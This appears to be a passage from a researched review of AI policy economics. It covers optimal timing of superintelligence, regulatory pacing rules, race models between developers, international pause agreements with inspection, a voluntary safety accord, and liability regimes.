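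This conclusion depends on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption that acceleration speeds up every sector equally, including those that produce safety. In another version of their paper, they write that the benefit can also disappear if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration itself adds enough risk.

AI may not meet these conditions. A developer that moves staff and chips from safety to capability research brings the danger sooner and delays protection against it. Policy may also fail, since governments can fund dangerous technology out of fear of their rivals. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, Carl Shulman objected that this fear can drive policy however rich people become. Another reader asked why many of the draft's graphs cover hundreds of years, when debates about AI risk usually cover 20 to 100. If the most dangerous stage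 of AI lasts only a year or two, people will not have time to grow rich and vote for larger safety budgets. The draft's argument is a good reason not to assume that slower is safer, but a weak reason to speed up capability research in particular.

### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. Bostrom counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and assumes superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent.

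A launch can be a better bet than never launching and still be worse than waiting. Waiting makes sense as long as a year of safety work improves the odds of survival by more than the year's ordinary deaths reduce them. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent, and ignore discounting. The best delay depends on how fast safety improves:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
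| 1 percent | none | 50% |
| 10 percent | 9 years | 19% |
| 50 percent | 4 years | 3% |
| 90 percent | 20 months | 1% |

Bostrom also finds that the longest delays are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If it achieves almost nothing, waiting loses lives for no gain, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system instead of weaker predecessors, and to slow down after they solve the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If researchers can test the system during the pause, they should base its length on the results, launching early if the tests go well and waiting if they go badly.

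The 97 percent figure is a poor guide to policy. Like Jones's model, the calculation treats a 1 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 1 percent of the population. It also gives no weight to future generations. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it out because the paper was getting too long. That analysis would favour longer delays wherever safety work still reduces the total risk, because ordinary deaths would no longer count against waiting.

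### Promising both safety and speed

A government that slows its own developers must consider how long a delay it can tolerate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard rate and to limit delay.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. A rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the regulator promises not to delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. It also promises to keep the combined hazard rate of three leading developers below 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent each.

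In the model, safety research builds up knowledge S, which reduces state and step risk in the same proportion:

hazard rate = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly S grows:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be about 57 times the cap. Safety research therefore has to halve it about 5.8 times.
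2. Developers normally spend 5 percent of their compute on safety research, which Gan assumes removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. Because of diminishing returns, spending all their compute on it makes the research only 2.7 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.9 months.
3. All the halvings together take at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay.

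The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as Gan assumes. If it is half as productive, the halvings take 34 months, and no schedule can keep both promises. The true minimum is higher than 0.57, because developers need some of the compute to build the models and the calculation leaves out step risk.

A monthly cap on the hazard rate can also still allow a high total risk. If the hazard rate stayed at the cap for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. A regulator that wants to limit the total risk should therefore cap it as well.

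### Learning first

Gan proposes a schedule that comes close to the minimum. Developers first spend a year using all their compute for safety research, without improving their models. They then develop the models exactly as they would have at full speed, but a year later.

This works because compute quadruples each year in the scenario. Capability research that would have taken 50 percent of a developer's compute takes only 12.5 percent a year later, which leaves 87.5 percent for safety. With this schedule, the regulator can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

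Customers pay for this by getting no AI services from these developers for 30 months. They lose all of the value of the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because the services are worth much more later. Better evidence about safety research would lower the price. A regulator that knew the assumed productivity was right could choose a cheaper schedule:

| | Must work at 0.69 of assumed productivity | Must work at assumed productivity |
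|---|---|---|
| Months of safety research first | 12 | 7.5 |
| Compute for customers during development | 0% | 39% |
| Loss of service value over two years | 100% | 52% |
| Loss of service value over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | 8% | 8% |

Learning first is the opposite of Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause late. The disagreement is mainly about whether lessons from weaker models will apply to stronger ones. In Gan's main scenario, they apply fully, and a 12-month pause for safety research does the most good at the start. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause is month 9. Pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. By the time of a late pause, however, the existing models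 are dangerous themselves, and the hazard may already have passed the cap.

Gan says that the scenario's magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. For instance, Gan derives the 8.3 percent from a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that good regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause. Many researchers put the risk much lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent and the cap stayed the same, the final model's hazard would be only about 4 times the cap, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.2. The method is more useful than the numbers because it shows what the regulator needs to measure.

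### Rules that are easier to enforce

Nobody can read a hazard rate off a meter. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore listed a cap on risk as the last of four options, after three that inspectors could check more easily:

- a temporary pause, with all compute serving customers
- compute floors, which reserve for example 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research
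- a rule that developers may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
- a cap on existential risk, such as 1 percent per company per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk.

A developer could evade a compute floor by labeling capability research as safety research. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would require developers to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A developer that cheated would then give its discoveries to competitors.

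The first three rules fix how developers work, so the dates at which new capabilities arrive do not depend on whether safety research succeeds. The risk does. Under a cap, the risk stays fixed and the dates move. (Economists know a similar choice from pollution policy, where a tax fixes the price of polluting and a quota fixes the amount.) Gan calculates what each rule would do if safety research achieved nothing:

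| Rule | What inspectors must check | Effect on the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start | That no compute trains or improves models | Falls by 4.7 percentage points |
| Compute floors | What developers use their compute for | Rises by 5.4 points |
| Older models for AI research (a 21-month lag) | Which models do the research | Rises by 16.8 points |
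| Cap on monthly risk | The risk itself | Developers cannot finish without breaking the cap |

Compute floors raise the risk because they stretch development from 18 to 30 months, so people spend longer with every dangerous model while the steps remain as risky as before. The lag on research models raises the risk more because it slows progress most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project has the opposite concern about floors, that fixed compute shares add most of the extra time too early. It expects safety research to work best late in development, with help from smarter AI.

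The pause lowers the risk because compute keeps growing while developers wait, so they pass through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. This assumes that rushing does not make each step more dangerous. Bostrom lists a build-up of unused compute, followed by explosive progress, among the ways a pause could backfire.

Across ten versions of the model in which safety research has some effect, compute floors lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The AI Futures Project still considers a risk cap the best option if assessors can estimate risk well. A cap would reward a developer for withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design, not only for going slower. But companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

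### How much time is enough?

In September 2026, Amodei argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well, because current models are capable enough to teach researchers a lot about alignment. How much the risk would fall depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's model, a year spent only on safety research cuts all later hazard by a factor of 17 at the assumed productivity, but only by half at a quarter of that productivity.

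Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, then moves to limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then to global coordination. In November, he added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but still opposed a pause. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If safety research is as slow as Lifland believes, the United States cannot make the risk very low by slowing down alone and still keep its lead.

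OpenAI proposed limiting capability itself. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Jakub Pachocki suggested on 22 November that developers agree on limits based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its initial training but before further training with rewards, and a lower score means better prediction. At GPT-3.5's level, the score was about 2.7, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. The score was about 2.1 when models began solving open maths problems. Developers would not cross the first limit until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour reached a specified milestone.

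On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders backed shared limits on superintelligence. They would let the limits loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which works only if perplexity tracks the capabilities that make a model dangerous.

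Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. The Rupture Brief uses Kaplan's figures to show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, because o1 gained its extra ability in later training. A developer at the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for high-scoring answers. Kaplan warns that this may be the more dangerous way to improve them.

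Each company also measures perplexity on its own private code, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. A common test would solve this if outsiders ran it and kept its contents secret. That test would not detect gains from later training, so a workable limit would also need tests of the finished models.

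## Analysing races between developers and agreements to slow down

A shared limit on AI capabilities slows development only if developers keep to it, and each of them may gain by breaking it while its rivals comply. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 billion dollars, which goes to the first to build a certain system. Each also has other business worth 50 billion, and a catastrophe would wipe out everything. They can work carefully or fast. At equal speeds they have even chances of winning, and a fast developer always beats a careful one. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both are careful, 20 percent if one is fast and 30 percent if both are. (The figures are invented.)

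If both are careful, each expects 0.9 × (50 + 50), or 90 billion dollars. If only A goes fast, A expects 0.8 × (50 + 100), or 120 billion, and B expects 0.8 × 50, or 40 billion.

| Expected value for A and B, billions of dollars | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 90 and 90 | 40 and 120 |
| **A is fast** | 120 and 40 | 70 and 70 |

Developer A does better by going fast whatever developer B does. It gets 120 instead of 90 if B is careful, and 70 instead of 40 if B is fast. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 70 each, although each would get 90 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

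### More rivals, and better information about them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

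Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the AI also becomes more dangerous by ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway (n is the number of teams). The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), so:

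risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, the formulas give these risks:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
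| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose from making its own AI dangerous. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners. At a μ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

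More surprisingly, information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it accepts an 80 percent risk of disaster to stay in front. Teams that don't know how close the race is have no reason to take such an extreme risk. However, this result depends on teams choosing their safety level only once, so they can use information about a rival to decide how much safety to give up, but not to respond to what the rival does.

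### How large each motive is

Developers may hurry for reasons other than the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates three motives. It uses the scenario from Gan's work on pacing, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three developers each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

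Gan measures the urge to race by how much a month of delay must lower the total hazard before a developer accepts it. If one rule set the speed of all three developers to maximise their joint profits, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough. A racing developer demands about 8.3 points:

| Motive | Contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Discounting: profits are worth less if they come later | 0.25 |
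| Harm to others: each developer ignores what a catastrophe would cost the other two | 0.5 |
| Contest: arriving sooner improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |

Gan does not measure the strength of the contest directly, but infers it from the research that the other two motives leave unexplained. The calculation assumes that racing developers use 50 percent of their compute for capability research, and finds how strong the contest must be to make them do so. If the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, a one-year head start must multiply a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

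The model then predicts what happens under other conditions:

| | Compute for capability research | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
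| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule counts only the developers' own profits. Even so, they would take almost four times as long if they could decide together.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which motive is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between 75 and 6 percent, but removing it after the harm to others closes only 39 percent, because the two motives reinforce each other. The average of the two is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and harm to others becomes the more important motive. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, would make developers spend exactly half of their compute on research, so the method can't be used for people who think the risk is that low.

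The results on the number of developers agree with *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. As Gan summarises it, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed. In Gan's experiment, each added developer instead brings its own compute. If each also brings its own hazard, developers may race less hard as their number grows, but in the cases Gan calculates, the total risk still rises.

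One careful developer makes a limited difference. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of the drop the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Publishing everything would slow developers much more in this model. If all developers released their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of its own research on the shared frontier. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. Gan notes that real releases come with a delay, that developers keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Open publication also makes dangerous capabilities available to criminals, a harm not included in the model.

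### Sharing the prize

If the prize drives the race, a smaller or more evenly divided prize should slow it. In the opening example, suppose the winner must give 40 percent of the prize to the loser. A developer that goes fast against a careful rival now expects 0.8 × (50 + 60), or 88 billion dollars, less than the 90 billion from being careful. A careful developer with a fast rival expects 0.8 × (50 + 40), or 72 billion, more than the 70 billion from going fast too. So both choose to be careful, and any share above 37.5 percent has this effect.

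The Windfall Clause is a proposal for developers to promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. It is easier to sign early, when nobody knows who will win. But a donation to the public does less to reduce the incentive to race than a payment to the loser would, because the loser still gets nothing. In the example, the winner would have to donate 86 percent of the prize for both developers to choose to be careful.

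A donation also leaves the winner with less to lose in a catastrophe. If the developers had no other business, even a donation of 99 percent would not stop the race, because it would shrink the rewards for going fast and for surviving by the same proportion. Enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, would stay at 1. The clause works better if developers have other valuable business to protect, or if they care about the good that a rival's donation would do.

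Gan's model gives a similar result. Cutting the prize by two thirds, while leaving the rest of each developer's value unchanged, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, but the race continues. The clause would also leave ordinary profits untouched, and developers compete for those too.

### People and language models in a race

These models assume that players work out their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people choose in practice. The experiment recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 people finished. In each round, a player chose either a safe move, which advanced 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of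 being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth 2 pounds, and tied players split the points.

Unsafe moves endangered only the player who made them. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table compares the groups' behaviour with what two players could expect in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules:

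| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe moves | Expected points each if both always play safe | Expected points each if both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players do slightly better by racing, so their unsafe moves make sense. At 90 percent, constant racing is ruinous, yet more than half of the moves were still unsafe. Even at that risk, a few unsafe moves can make sense. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds carries a 10 percent risk of a setback but turns a tie into a win, raising the expected score from 59 to 99 points.

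Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90 than at 60 percent, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. They then searched for other patterns and found that the rival's last move mattered most. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds that a player chose an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high.

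The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe moves. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. After rounds in which both players had played safe, the player who was behind was more likely to play unsafe, but this effect is statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses.

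Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. They compared 60 player records from each of seven models with the 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
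| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but the models' play varied less than people's. A clustering program sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

The wording of the instructions also changed the models' choices. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it made unsafe moves 6 percent of the time if its instructions described a cautious executive and 63 percent of the time if they described a risk-seeking one. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. It would be a mistake to use such models as stand-ins for company executives, or to treat their moves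 as a measure of how safe the models are.

The human experiment is more informative, because it shows that people often match a rival's risky move even when this endangers their own earnings. It cannot show how strongly a company would react with billions of dollars at stake and a board to answer to. It also had no comparison group of people developing alone, so it cannot establish that competition caused the unsafe moves. Each setback hurt only one player, so the experiment leaves out the shared danger that makes an AI race a problem for everyone else.

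### When restraint can last

Rivals who race repeatedly can punish each other, which gives them a reason to be careful that they wouldn't have in a single race. Suppose the two developers from the opening example face the same choice with every new generation of models. Each promises to be careful until the other goes fast, and to go fast forever after that. Breaking the promise gains a developer 30 billion dollars once and costs it 20 billion in every later generation. Keeping the promise is better if the developer values each generation at least 60 percent as much as the one before. A catastrophe would also prevent all later generations, and including that lowers the requirement to about 50 percent.

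The threat to race has to be believable. It is believable here because a developer facing a fast rival gets 70 billion dollars by racing and only 40 billion by staying careful.

Punishment also has to come soon enough. If each generation counts 90 percent as much as the last, and the risk of the game ending is ignored, the promise holds when a cheater can expect four generations of undetected gains but fails when it can expect five. The threat also doesn't work in a final round. A developer that expects the next model to settle the contest has no later punishment to fear, so it has the same incentives as in a single race.

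In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would restrain themselves without government involvement. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the most capable model is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently.

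Suppose that profits grow by 10 percent a year if both companies race, and by 5 percent if both pace themselves to stay level with safety knowledge. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the companies prefer pacing together only when that risk is above 5 percent a year, which is the profit growth they would give up. At 4 percent a year they would rather race, although the chance of disaster within ten years would be about one in three. Companies that are able to cooperate can therefore still choose a level of risk that the public would reject. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also cared about society's losses.

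Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome among strategies that depend just on the current state of the race. When the danger is high, the racing strategy they study is no longer stable, but pacing is. At intermediate levels, both are stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An agreement without penalties could help in this middle range because it might change those expectations. Faster safety progress and greater patience also favour pacing, but neither guarantees it.

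Hidden models make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a company's internal progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only when it deploys a model. The longer this takes, the larger the secret lead a company can build before its rival responds. (Another of their 2026 papers studies how the speed of monitoring affects a race in which stopping is irreversible.)

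Information about rivals therefore increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once, but supports restraint in models where companies can respond to each other. Disclosure is most useful when it comes with an agreed response. A report that only tells developers how close the race is could make them hurry.

### Why agreements weaken as compute grows

Agreements between countries have the same detection problem, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that it can get worse over time. In the paper's model, a follower is six months behind the leading country. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its lag, because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

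A leader that slows down alone can increase the global risk. A monthly cap on hazard, one of the pacing rules for a single country, lowers the risk posed by the leader's own models from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the same cap raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower catches up when the models are most dangerous.

If both countries pause capability research for 12 months but continue safety research, the global risk falls from 80 to 27 percent. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent, assuming the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is 79 percent, so a pause may achieve little unless the follower also becomes safer.

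During the pause, the capability gap stays the same while both countries keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumes research can therefore catch up faster after a longer pause. It takes 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two.

Inspectors have to find the cheating within that time, often enough to make it unattractive. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time and 1 for an open race, which is also what a country gets if inspectors catch it. A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But as the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to reach 32 percent, and inspections cost more. The countries will pay only while the agreement leaves them better off than a race:

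| Months since the pause began | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Inspection rate needed, expected findings per month | Payoff after paying for inspections (a race pays 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In this example the agreement can last until month 18.9. Its terms can change that date considerably:

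| Change to the example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| Inspections cost half as much | month 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | month 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | month 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | cannot start |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | cannot start |

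The general conclusion is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute grows and the best models stay frozen, the time to respond must shrink. A limit on new chips would therefore be a useful part of a long pause, because it would slow that growth.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. If the payoffs use the 80 percent risk from the race scenario, the leader would initially rather let the follower advance than restart the race, so its threat to do so is not credible. The agreement can then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly. If a race carries a 28 percent risk, avoiding it is worth less, and the countries almost immediately become unwilling to pay for the inspections.

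What the follower gains by cheating also depends on whether a temporary lead is valuable. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a loss in itself, for example because the follower could use its lead while it lasts. But in the main example, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating, and the shrinking catch-up time is much less of a threat.

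### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent agreement between American developers deals with safety procedures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, who quotes the White House text, each company agrees to set up four layers of checks:

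- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board, also independent, that reviews the findings.

The companies also agree to hold regular meetings on shared safety standards. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. It sets no penalties or limits on the speed of development, and does not require companies to publish audit results. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports the phrase "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

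The accord does not change the motive to race, because a faster developer still has a better chance of winning the prize. So in Gan's model it does not slow development, though it can make development safer. If the audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Developers would undo part of the benefit, because the lower danger would lead them to raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, using compute that would otherwise serve customers. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4 percent.

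Outside auditors could help with hidden models if they examine systems before deployment. But if the findings stay inside the company, its rivals learn nothing from the audit and cannot respond to a secret advance. The accord also sets out no agreed response, which leaves rivals to speed up their own development.

The accord's purpose is to improve safety controls, so it would be unfair to judge it only by its effect on speed. Gan's model does not measure how well those controls work. An unfavourable audit might persuade a board to hold back a dangerous AI model, but that company would then be slowing down alone while its rivals carried on.

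Developers could use the regular meetings to negotiate a common limit on speed. However, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may conflict with antitrust law, and Gan notes that even the meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A limit set by law would avoid this problem and could also bind developers that did not sign the accord. Turning the accord's four layers into law would not be enough to limit speed, because each developer could pass its audits and still go as fast as it liked.

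## Making developers bear the cost of the risks they create

A government can change what developers pay for taking risks and leave the decisions to them, instead of limiting speed directly. In the release example from the opening section, a test costing 10 billion dollars lowers the chance of a 2 trillion dollar disaster from 2 to 1 percent. The test cuts society's total expected cost from 40 to 30 billion dollars, but it raises the developer's expected cost from 10 to 15 billion because the developer has only 500 billion to lose. A policy has to make testing more attractive by over 5 billion dollars to change the developer's decision.

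Economists have four main instruments for making developers bear the cost of the risks they create. Liability makes a developer compensate victims after a disaster, while insurance makes it pay an insurer in advance to cover that compensation. A tax charges the developer for the risk whether or not anything goes wrong. Tradable permits limit the total amount of a risky activity and let developers buy and sell shares of that total.

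### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm its model causes, however careful it was. American law already applies this rule to activities it considers abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A common way to judge this is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. For example, if a test would cost 10 billion dollars and prevent 20 billion dollars of expected harm, skipping it would be negligent.

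Either rule would give a developer that could pay all the damages a reason to test before release. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay 40 billion dollars if it released now and 30 billion if it tested first. Under negligence, the figures would be 40 billion and 10 billion, because a developer that has tested owes no damages.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses parties that cannot pay what a court orders. Such judgment-proof parties take too little care and buy too little insurance. Under strict liability, the test saves the developer 1 percent of whatever it is able to pay, so a 10 billion dollar test is worth running only if the developer has more than 1 trillion dollars in assets. Under negligence, the threshold falls to 500 billion dollars, because testing removes the whole liability instead of half of it.

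That advantage depends on how often courts recognise the missing test as negligence. If they do so only 80 percent of the time, the developer needs 625 billion dollars in assets before testing pays. At 50 percent it needs 1 trillion dollars, the same as under strict liability, and below 50 percent strict liability works better.

Victims may also struggle to prove that the missing test made a difference. American courts usually require them to show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose the test lowered the risk of disaster from 2 to 1.2 percent. It would prevent 16 billion dollars of expected harm and be well worth its cost, but it would stop only 40 percent of disasters. No victim could show that the test would probably have prevented their disaster, so a negligent developer might pay nothing.

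A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a related argument for strict liability. It says developers should ask what would make their systems safe, not what they must do to stop California's attorney general from proving that their safety plan was inadequate. The best objection, according to the commentary, is the effect on innovation, and its reply is that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

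This reply is incomplete because developers don't collect all the benefits they create. Suppose a tested model would earn its developer $15 billion after testing costs but still have an expected harm of $20 billion. If nobody else gains, society is better off without the model. Strict liability would keep the developer from releasing it, provided the developer could pay for the harm in full, but negligence liability would not. If customers gain $30 billion more than they pay, however, the release is worth $25 billion to society, and strict liability would still prevent it.

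### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Proposed American legislation includes both negligence and strict liability rules. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act* would also require foreign providers to register an agent, which matters because damages deter only developers that a court can reach. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model state bill with strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control.

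Two newer proposals focus on third parties, people who never agreed to deal with the AI system. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

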